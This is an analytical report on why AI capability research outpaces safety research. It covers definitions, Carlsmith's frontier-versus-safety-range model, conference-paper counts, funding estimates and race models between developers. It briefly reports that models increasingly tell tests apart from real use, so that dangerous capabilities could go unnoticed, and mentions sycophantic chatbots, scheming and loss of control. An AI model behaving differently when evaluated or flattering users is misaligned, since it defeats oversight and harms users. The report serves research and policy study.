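# The gap between AI capability research and safety research: its causes, its size, and proposals for human-centred release

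## What the gap between capability and safety research means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop general-purpose AI systems, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks for users. Capability research makes these systems able to do more, while safety research tries to keep them from doing harm. Many people in the field complain that capability research gets far more money and prestige, and that companies therefore release systems before anyone understands their effects on users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), an agenda with more than a hundred contributors, makes part of this complaint: "Investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts."

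The complaint about the gap between capability and safety research contains several claims. One is about budgets, one is about what science knows, and one is about what happens to users. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Definitions, and a case that strains them

*Capability research* is work that enables AI systems to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. One example is inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power when it answers, so that it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique with large gains on the harder problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

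*Safety research* is work meant to reduce the harm AI systems cause through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. For example, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, from models that anyone can download and modify. They aim to remove it so thoroughly that others cannot train it back in, and they test the result by attacking it themselves. If they succeed, the model can do less than before. The Singapore Consensus lists this work among its priorities and describes its subject as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

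Researchers have to choose how broadly to define safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted tens of thousands of conference papers with the help of language models, and treats the definitions as the study's main design decision. Silva's safety category covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A study of a hiring tool that rejects Black applicants is classed as ethics, though many people would call such a tool unsafe.

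*Interaction research* is the empirical study of how people use AI systems and how that use changes what they do, believe and feel. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, point to recent large experiments on whether users come to rely on chatbots emotionally. Their survey of experts counted only research that collects data directly from people, by interview, survey, experiment or fieldwork, so it excluded research that asks a language model to guess how people would react.

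*Human-centred evaluation* means testing an AI system by its measured effects on people, not by its answers alone. It uses the methods of interaction research to evaluate a particular system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an experiment with three conditions: people attempt a task with ordinary tools such as web search, the model attempts it alone, and people attempt it with the model's help. Comparing the results shows what the model added, and whether the person contributed anything or just passed on its output. An evaluation can involve people without measuring effects on them. For example, Google asked experts to judge a Gemini model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about weapons, but nobody measured what the answers would have enabled anyone to do.

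Methods that make a model follow instructions better are hard to classify as capability or safety research. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. This looks like safety work because a model that does what its user asked is less likely to do something nobody wanted. Silva classifies alignment training as safety. But Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, note that training on preferences over everyday tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent in general, because "users prefer smarter models". Bo and colleagues point out that the people comparing answers supply a training signal and nobody is studying them, so the method resembles interaction research but doesn't count as it.

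Safety research and capability research are hard to separate because the first is defined by its purpose and the second by its effects, so one method can easily be both. It is sensible to count such a method as both and measure how much it advanced each, since the paper's label can't show this.

### Where the idea came from

The complaint comes partly from earlier research on how people work with machines. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-step scale of automation, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the single scale with two axes, how much the computer does by itself and how much control the person keeps. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because there is no time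 for anyone to intervene. A piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for high levels of both. The cautionary example was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

Shneiderman also asked for measures beyond the design itself, including audit trails, open reporting of failures, and independent oversight by regulators, insurers and auditors. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) traces how other researchers extended the approach to machine learning and explainable AI.

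The other source is worry about catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that work meant to improve safety can also speed up capability. Suppose a researcher tries to raise a model's score on a safety test. One new version improves only that score. Another improves it by the same amount but is also more intelligent in general. Greater intelligence can help or harm, so nobody can say whether the second version lowered the total risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the extra gain a "capabilities externality" and urged safety researchers to report it and keep it small. They did not object to capability research as such, and warned against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing.

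Both corrections were to measure separately two things that people had been treating as one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) extends this advice to governance, arguing that a change in capability, in a model's behaviour or in a company's governance does not establish a change in the other two. Neither of the earlier works covers the whole complaint, though. Shneiderman wrote more about design than about who gets funded, and Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measurements of models.

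### Three gaps

The gap is easiest to picture as a difference in resources, meaning papers, people, money and computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of AI development, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. This ten-to-one split comes from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and is not a measurement of any company.

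The gap in *knowledge* is the distance between what developers can build and what they can build safely, and it may differ from the gap in spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that safety research will be harder to accelerate than capability research, even when AI systems do the work, because safety is harder to measure. If so, a laboratory could split its budget evenly between the two and still fall behind on safety. But if the safety problems turned out to be easy, a budget weighted towards capability would be fine. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models as knowledge that accumulates and continues to protect later, stronger models.

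Researchers have also measured relatively little of how AI systems affect the many people who use them, partly because of how the tests are designed. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most safety evaluations judge single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. Overreliance and manipulation are *interaction harms*, which develop over repeated use, even though each answer may look fine.

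Safety research can grow without focusing more on the people AI affects. By Silva's count, safety's share of conference papers rose about thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, while the share of safety papers mentioning harm to people stayed near one in nine. Bo and colleagues describe an older case, in which explainable AI researchers built many techniques on the untested assumption that people decide better when they can see a model's reasons. Studies with people then found that explanations can increase overreliance and make decisions worse.

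### Carlsmith's model of the knowledge gap

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the knowledge gap simply, with AI capability on a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it can develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) states the condition more strictly, saying that deployment is safe if and only if the safety range is above the capability frontier.

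Safety progress can help by raising the range, risk evaluation by estimating where the range and the frontier lie, and capability restraint by holding the frontier back. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

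Suppose, for example, that the frontier starts at 100 and rises 14 points a year, while the safety range starts at 95 and rises 8. The developer begins 5 points beyond what it can do safely. After one year the frontier is at 114 and the range at 103, so the shortfall has grown to 11 points. After two years it is 17.

| Yearly growth | Shortfall at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Shortfall gone |
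|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 14, safety range 8 | 5 | 11 | 17 | Never |
| Frontier 14, safety range 16 | 5 | 3 | 1 | After 2.5 years |
| Frontier 7, safety range 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | After 5 years |

Doubling safety progress and halving frontier growth both close the gap, and both do so at a level of 135, because the ratio of safety progress to frontier growth is the same (16 to 14 and 8 to 7). A developer that doubles safety progress spends two and a half years outside its safety range, while one that halves frontier growth spends five. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes two kinds of hazard, one that builds up with every month an unsafe system is in use and one that builds up with each gain in capability. The extra time matters if the danger is of the first kind. Stopping frontier growth entirely works better than either option, since the safety range catches up with a frontier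 frozen at 100 in about seven and a half months.

By this calculation, speeding up safety progress is more effective than slowing capability growth. But a developer can decide to slow down, while nobody knows how to double safety progress at will. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has even measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The third row also assumes that safety research keeps its pace when the frontier slows. Some people who favour fast development disagree, arguing that safety researchers need the newest models, both to study and to use as assistants. If halving frontier growth also halved safety progress, to 4 points a year, the shortfall would be 8 after one year and 11 after two. This is the original path at half speed, so the only gain would be delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speed works against safety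 research, because when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety work. How far safety research depends on the frontier is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about slowing down depends on the answer.

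The starting points matter as much as the growth rates. If the safety range had begun at 150, the developer would stay safe for more than eight years at the growth rates in the first row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a similar gap as capability minus the capacity to control it, and cautions that a widening gap does not by itself establish inadequate control. Evidence that capability is growing faster than safety therefore does not yet show that anything now in use is unsafe.

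Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists much that it omits. For example, capability has many dimensions, and one developer's caution does not make its competitors cautious. One commenter on the follow-up essay, *AI for AI safety*, doubts the idea of a safety range because an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. The objection is strongest for interaction harms. A fairly weak chatbot that agrees with everything could harm a lonely user more than a stronger one that doesn't, in which case no single level of capability separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

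Carlsmith also leaves out developers that know how to build something safely but build it unsafely. This omission matters in practice because, according to the Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

### The argument in five premises

With the gaps apart, the complaint becomes an argument whose steps can fail one at a time.

1. Companies, funders and academic institutions reward capability work more than safety work.
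2. Those rewards steer what researchers do.
3. Safety knowledge therefore lags behind capability.
4. The lag reaches users, because companies release systems whose effects they do not yet understand.
5. Release rules based on evidence from people would narrow the gap.

The "therefore" in the third premise is justified only if rewards that favour capability cause safety to lag. If more capable models were automatically safer, rewards could strongly favour capability without safety lagging. And if safety lags mainly because it is hard to measure, the lag would continue even if the rewards changed.

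The fourth premise doesn't follow from a lag in safety research alone, since a developer could keep a poorly understood model in-house or catch its faults in testing. But those faults have become harder to catch, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as Bengio and colleagues report. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

The fifth premise comes from medicine. For effects on mental health, the Singapore Consensus calls for real-world trials with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". This proposal doesn't depend on the first three premises, since such trials could be worthwhile even if the rewards were perfectly balanced. It could also fail even if the other four premises hold, because trials with users detect harms to users and would miss a loss of control inside a developer's own data centres before release. Trials also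 take time, and the systems keep changing while they run. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves the public exposed. Requiring evidence before release would shift some of the burden of waiting from the public to the developer.

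## How many papers, how much money and how much compute go to safety

Outsiders can't see how companies divide their researchers' time, but they can count what researchers publish. In November 2026 Silva reported that ten conferences accepted 69,290 main-track papers between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI. About three quarters of the papers came from the four machine learning conferences.

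### How Silva sorted the papers

Silva used language models to classify each paper by its title and abstract, in two passes. A keyword search would have misclassified many papers, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as making a model follow human values.

In the first pass, a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, put every paper into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, since the second pass could only remove papers. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. In the second pass, another version of the model, with about 4,100 words of instructions, scored how central safety was to each candidate. Silva dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

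Silva checked the labels by running samples of several hundred papers through Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass, and 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough in the second. Most papers pass the second test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, and a measure that avoids this problem gave 0.79 for the second pass.

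One of the study's authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. Agreement was lowest for the first pass, at 12 of 30, and the author would have left out all 18 of the mislabelled papers. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistake they shared is still in the data.

### A shrinking ratio and a growing difference

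| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% | 203 | 6,878 |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% | 66 | 10,416 |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% | 24 | 13,353 |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 15 | 17,596 |

Non-safety papers outnumbered safety papers by about 203 to 1 in 2020 and by about 15 to 1 in 2025. The absolute difference still more than doubled, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Whether the gap is closing or widening therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as a difference.

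The ratio of safety papers to capability papers is a better measure of how researchers divide their attention than the difference between the two counts. The difference shrinks only if safety supplies more than half of all additional papers, so it would have grown between 2020 and 2025 even if safety had supplied 49 percent of them. Safety supplied about 9 percent (1,248 of 13,214).

The thirteenfold rise in safety's share also needs care, because it starts from 34 papers. Silva reports that the looser first-pass count runs about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final one in every year. By that count, safety's share would have risen roughly fourfold, from a little over 2 percent to about 8 percent. Safety grew quickly by either count, but the multiple depends heavily on how the models classified a few borderline papers in 2020.

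Not all of the "other" papers are capability research. In 2025 they included 1,213 papers on AI ethics, along with work on reliability, learning theory, linguistics and scientific applications. Silva did not count capability papers separately, but if half of the other papers in 2025 were capability research, the ratio of capability to safety papers would be about 7 to 1. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 398 are about alignment training, which often makes models more useful as well as safer.

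The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Researchers who build safety tests often publish in those places, so 6.4 percent may be too low. But companies also describe a lot of their capability work in their own reports, and it isn't obvious which omission is larger.

### How definitions change the answer

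*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses a broader definition of safety that includes discrimination, hate speech, misinformation and factual errors. The two University of Copenhagen researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for keywords. They found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12 percent of the total.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted only generative AI papers from six leading American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) selected papers using lists of safety and ethics keywords, then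 checked them with a language model.

| Study | Papers covered | Years | Safety papers | Share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten conferences | 2025 | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% | 15 |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences | 2025 | Over 2,000 of about 18,000 | About 12% | 7 |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | Generative AI papers | 2020 to March 2025 | 438 of 3,578 | 12% | 7 |
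| Strauss and colleagues, companies | Generative AI papers | 2020 to March 2025 | 255 of 1,527 | 17% | 5 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, with workshops | 2020 to 2025 | 2,874 of 102,329 | 2.8% | 35 |

The share in the last row is lower than Silva's, even though Roytburg and Miller define safety more broadly, because they pooled six years, most of them from before the boom, and their data lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Silva's share over the same six years is only 3.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller also put 609 papers that matched both safety and ethics keywords into a mixed category, and adding those would raise their share to 3.4 percent.

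Silva compared the two sets of labels using 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. The labels mostly match for ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva's first pass labelled only 27 percent as safety, with 31 percent under reliability and 32 percent under general machine learning. Much of the disagreement concerns robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its inputs change. Robustness counts as safety in engineering and in earlier research agendas, but it has little to do with losing control of a powerful system.

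The definition of safety research affects its measured growth rate even more than its measured share. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that safety's share rose from about 9 percent in 2022 to about 12 percent in 2025, an increase of a third. Silva found that it rose from 0.7 percent in 2021 and 2022 together to 6.4 percent in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader definition includes research on bias and factual errors, which was already well established in 2022, so their figure started higher. Most of the growth was in research on highly capable systems.

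The companies' 17 percent is some evidence against the view that industry neglects safety more than universities do, but Strauss and colleagues give reasons for caution. Their alignment category includes work that makes systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and making a system functional or helpful is close to capability work. Companies also leave a growing share of their research unpublished. If they withhold capability results more than safety results, safety will make up a larger share of their published research than of all their research.

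### What the safety papers measure

Silva also recorded what kinds of methods and evidence each abstract describes. A paper can use several, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
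| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Human studies make up 1.1 percent of the safety papers, or about 24 papers in six years, which is the clearest number available for how rarely safety researchers study people. In ethics research the share is almost ten times as high, at about one paper in ten. Silva coded only abstracts, so the count could leave out small user studies reported in the body of a paper, but a paper built around a user study would normally mention it in the abstract.

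The safety papers also concentrate on a few subjects. Interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training account for 72 percent of them. Only 28 papers in total cover the topics that the field discusses most in public, which are scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, control of untrusted systems, and biological risk.

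The other counts found just as little research on harms to users. Among roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten on how AI affects people's thinking and mental health. Strauss and colleagues searched for work on flattery, persuasion, addictive design and similar behaviour. After splitting papers among institutions, they found 16 from the universities and 6 from the companies. None dealt with addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

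Silva focuses mainly on racial harm. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as a field in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because research on social bias in language models counted as ethics under the classification instructions, unless a paper treated it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and adds a measure that doesn't depend on the class. Of 254 papers focused on race, in either class, only three use safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

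Some of those 254 papers report that tools used in safety work, including filters for toxic language, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. These papers were framed and published as ethics research, and a safety researcher who builds such a filter may never come across them because ethics and safety researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 percent of collaborations are within one of the two groups, and that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between them.

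### Money given, promised and predicted

Funding figures are harder to compare than paper counts because people quote grants, pledges and forecasts side by side and mix single-year amounts with running totals.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. Single organisations now raise sums of that size from philanthropy. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reported more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Redwood Research, another non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports both. Either sum may have to last several years, so neither should be read as an annual budget.

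The largest funding totals come from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and maps the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI. Weiss-Blatt estimated that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI (Fortune, November 2025). Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map totals nearly $3 billion. Both figures are cumulative, and only part of the money went to research. Many of the groups campaign for strict regulation or a halt to AI development, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety money was also going into elections.

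AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, 61 percent of all venture capital that year, according to *The AI Race* (2026), a personal website that compiles industry statistics. The figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If it is roughly right, AI companies raised about 86 times Weiss-Blatt's larger total in a single year.

This comparison understates the funding gap because it sets many years of giving to safety against one year of investment, and omits whatever Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on AI out of their own revenue. It also overstates the gap, because venture capital pays for salespeople and data centres as well as research, and some of it pays for the companies' own safety teams.

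The cost of those teams is the biggest unknown in the calculation. If AI companies spent 2 percent of that year's venture capital on safety, that would be about $5.2 billion, more than the total on Weiss-Blatt's map. Estimates based on philanthropy alone could therefore miss most of the money, and outsiders cannot calculate the true spending ratio without the companies' accounts.

Stan describes a possible further $40 billion a year, which depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Donors could spend that money on any charitable cause, so it would be a mistake to count it as safety funding yet.

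These fortunes also depend on the value of the companies whose products worry safety researchers. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading developers are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied would have guessed a chance above 10 percent. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's main donors, also hold a lot of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would reduce the wealth of established and new donors at the same time. Another reply suggested that this might not matter much, since safety funding would be less useful if AI had stalled. That seems right for the most extreme risks, but hundreds of millions of people would still be using existing chatbots after a crash.

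### Computing power and staff

The AI Futures Project assumes that 50 percent of computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. On that assumption, safety gets about 9 percent (5 parts in 55) of the computing power used for the two kinds of research combined. The ratio of capability to safety is 10 to 1, but with capability still at 50 percent, it would be 25 to 1 if safety's true share were 2 percent and 5 to 1 if it were 10 percent.

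A company's promise to devote computing power to safety doesn't show how much it used. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible for that work in May 2024.

Better records would help, but someone would still have to decide how to classify work that counts as both safety and capability. Some safety work needs little computing power. Examining a trained model's internals, for example, usually takes far less than training it, so a laboratory could have a large safety staff that uses a small share of its computing power.

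Counts of people have a similar problem. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, but just 1,233 of them had written two or more of the papers in the dataset. The others may include students who moved on, specialists who helped with one project, and full-time safety researchers who publish elsewhere. The size of the academic field therefore depends heavily on how many papers someone must have written to be counted, and neither figure measures how many people work on safety inside companies.

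### Can a field that grows this fast be neglected?

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold in five years, while the conferences' total output nearly tripled. Donors who once gave tens of millions of dollars may soon give billions. One could reasonably conclude that safety is no longer neglected, and some critics go further. Silva argues that safety now dominates the field at the expense of research on present harms, and by 2025 safety papers did slightly outnumber ethics papers. Fortune reported that David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

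Growth alone doesn't show whether safety research is neglected, because a field that starts with 34 papers can grow very fast and still be small. The growth is also slowing. The number of safety papers rose 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2024, then 2.2-fold the year after. Judging whether the field is neglected also requires some idea of how large it should be.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, bases its estimate on the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person each year, or roughly 5 percent of national output. The United States gave up a similar share, about 4 percent of its output, during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a risk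 of death of around 0.3 percent.

With American output at roughly $30 trillion a year, 5 percent is $1.5 trillion. By any of the totals, spending on AI safety is nowhere near that. The calculation gives the value of removing the risk, which money may not be able to do. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much, and one whose researchers had no idea what to do with the money would be worth nothing. People who put the risk far below 1 percent will also get a far smaller number. The estimate is a good argument that safety spending could rise a great deal before it became wasteful, but whether it should rise now depends on whether there are good projects to fund.

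The largest funder of safety research seems to think that important problems remain unsolved for lack of people to lead the work. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited founders to start new safety organisations because "there are critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Since Coefficient Giving is advertising for founders, it probably isn't short of money, at least for those problems.

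This fits the uneven distribution of papers across topics. Silva counts 761 papers on interpretability, which is hard to call neglected, but only two on control and one on biological risk. The real numbers for control and biological risk must be higher, because some of that work appears outside conferences and researchers have good reasons not to publish everything they learn about biological weapons. Few papers examine how chatbots affect their users' mental health, and secrecy doesn't explain that gap. Funders who give more to "AI safety" without specifying a topic are likely to get more of what the field already produces, which is mostly research on models.

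## Why companies and their rivals put capability first

A few companies own the strongest AI models and most of the computing power for studying them. Donors can pay for safety research elsewhere, but only the companies decide how carefully to build their own systems. Many of their leaders take the danger seriously. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded in large part to reduce large-scale risks. Indifference therefore doesn't explain well why such companies would put capability first, and most researchers look at incentives instead.

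### Revenue, leads and launch dates

Companies earn more from more capable models because customers pay more for a model that can do more of their work. Much of the benefit of safety, however, goes to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which $95 million would have fallen on users and bystanders and $5 million on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard is well worth having overall, but the company loses a net $5 million by paying for it. If the company publishes the method, its rivals can copy it for free.

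Rivals also make waiting expensive. A company that spends three months testing a finished model before release earns nothing from it in that time, and a competitor may release something better. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes how strong this pressure had become by September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock-market listings at valuations in the trillions, which they could justify only by offering steadily better models. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the developers would have to earn that back. They also had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

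A company uses the same chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers. Products have launch dates and revenue targets, while long-term safety research often has neither, so managers can postpone it more easily when chips or engineers run short. Even managers who think safety research is important will keep postponing it if they resolve each shortage in favour of the nearest deadline.

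A monopolist would still have revenue and launch dates, but it would not fear losing its lead to a rival. Economists have paid most attention to this fear because it can push companies into an outcome that all of them would rather avoid.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, such as market leadership, and each decides whether to be careful or careless. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Carelessness saves time, so a careful company has only a 30 percent chance against a careless one. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if both are careless, 12 percent if one is, and 5 percent if neither is. Each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

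Each company's expected result is its chance of the prize times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 100:

| Company's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 − 5 = 45 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Careless | 70 − 12 = 58 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. It gets 58 instead of 45 if the rival is careful, and 30 instead of 18 if the rival is careless. Both companies therefore choose to be careless and get 30 each, although they would have got 45 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

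Both companies in this example judge the danger correctly. Carelessness adds 7 or 8 percentage points of risk, which lowers a company's expected payoff by 7 or 8, but it also raises the company's chance of winning the prize by 20 points, which adds 20. If each company also counted its rival's losses from a catastrophe, the expected loss from carelessness would double to 14 or 16, which is still less than 20. But if a lottery awarded the prize, being careful wouldn't reduce a company's chance of winning, so both companies would be careful. With these numbers, the contest for the prize does more damage than the fact that the companies share the risk.

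The result changes if a catastrophe costs each company 300. Against a careful rival, a company now gets 35 from care and 34 from carelessness. Against a careless rival, it gets −6 from care and −10 from carelessness. Care is now slightly better whatever the rival does. Against a careless rival, care lowers the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, so it is the better choice once 8 percent of the cost exceeds the 20 a company gives up by being careful, which happens when the cost passes 250. Against a careful rival, care lowers the risk by only 7 points, so the cost must exceed about 286. Between those two figures, each company does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses.

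The race argument therefore depends on how much companies think they have at stake. A company that would lose 300 in a catastrophe would still race if its leaders believed that carelessness added only 4 percentage points of risk, because they would expect carelessness to lose them 12 and gain them 20. Rivals can also hold different beliefs. If one company puts the loss at 300 and the other puts it at 100, the first is careful, the second is careless, and the careless one wins 70 percent of the time, so competition can favour the company that worries least. The calculation leaves out the public's losses, so a catastrophe in which everyone else lost 10,000 would not change any number in the table.

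Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar table for countries racing to build AI that matches the best humans at everything. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its opponent does. After arguing that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. The dilemma remains, because 1 is still better than the 0 a country gets if only its opponent races. Their case against racing therefore also relies on the claim that a country can influence whether its opponent races. They also mention that human extinction might be worse than losing to the opponent. If so, mutual racing would be worth less than 0, and a country would do better to hold back even if its opponent were certain to race.

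### When rivals can watch and respond

Real companies make these choices repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Their model resembles Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range. In the model, disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

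The firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops at some distance above the safety level until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, so whether the firms race depends on what each expects of the other. In that case, public statements about slowing down could make a difference, even without a binding agreement.

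Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took into account some of the harm to society.

How people behave in a race may depend on their position as well as the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The result may not carry over directly to companies, which have boards, lawyers and investors, but it is a reason to watch the companies in second and third place as closely as the leader.

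### How much competition could speed things up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three.

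| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% | 35% at its two rivals | 57% |
| All three race, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule sets the speed that is best for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

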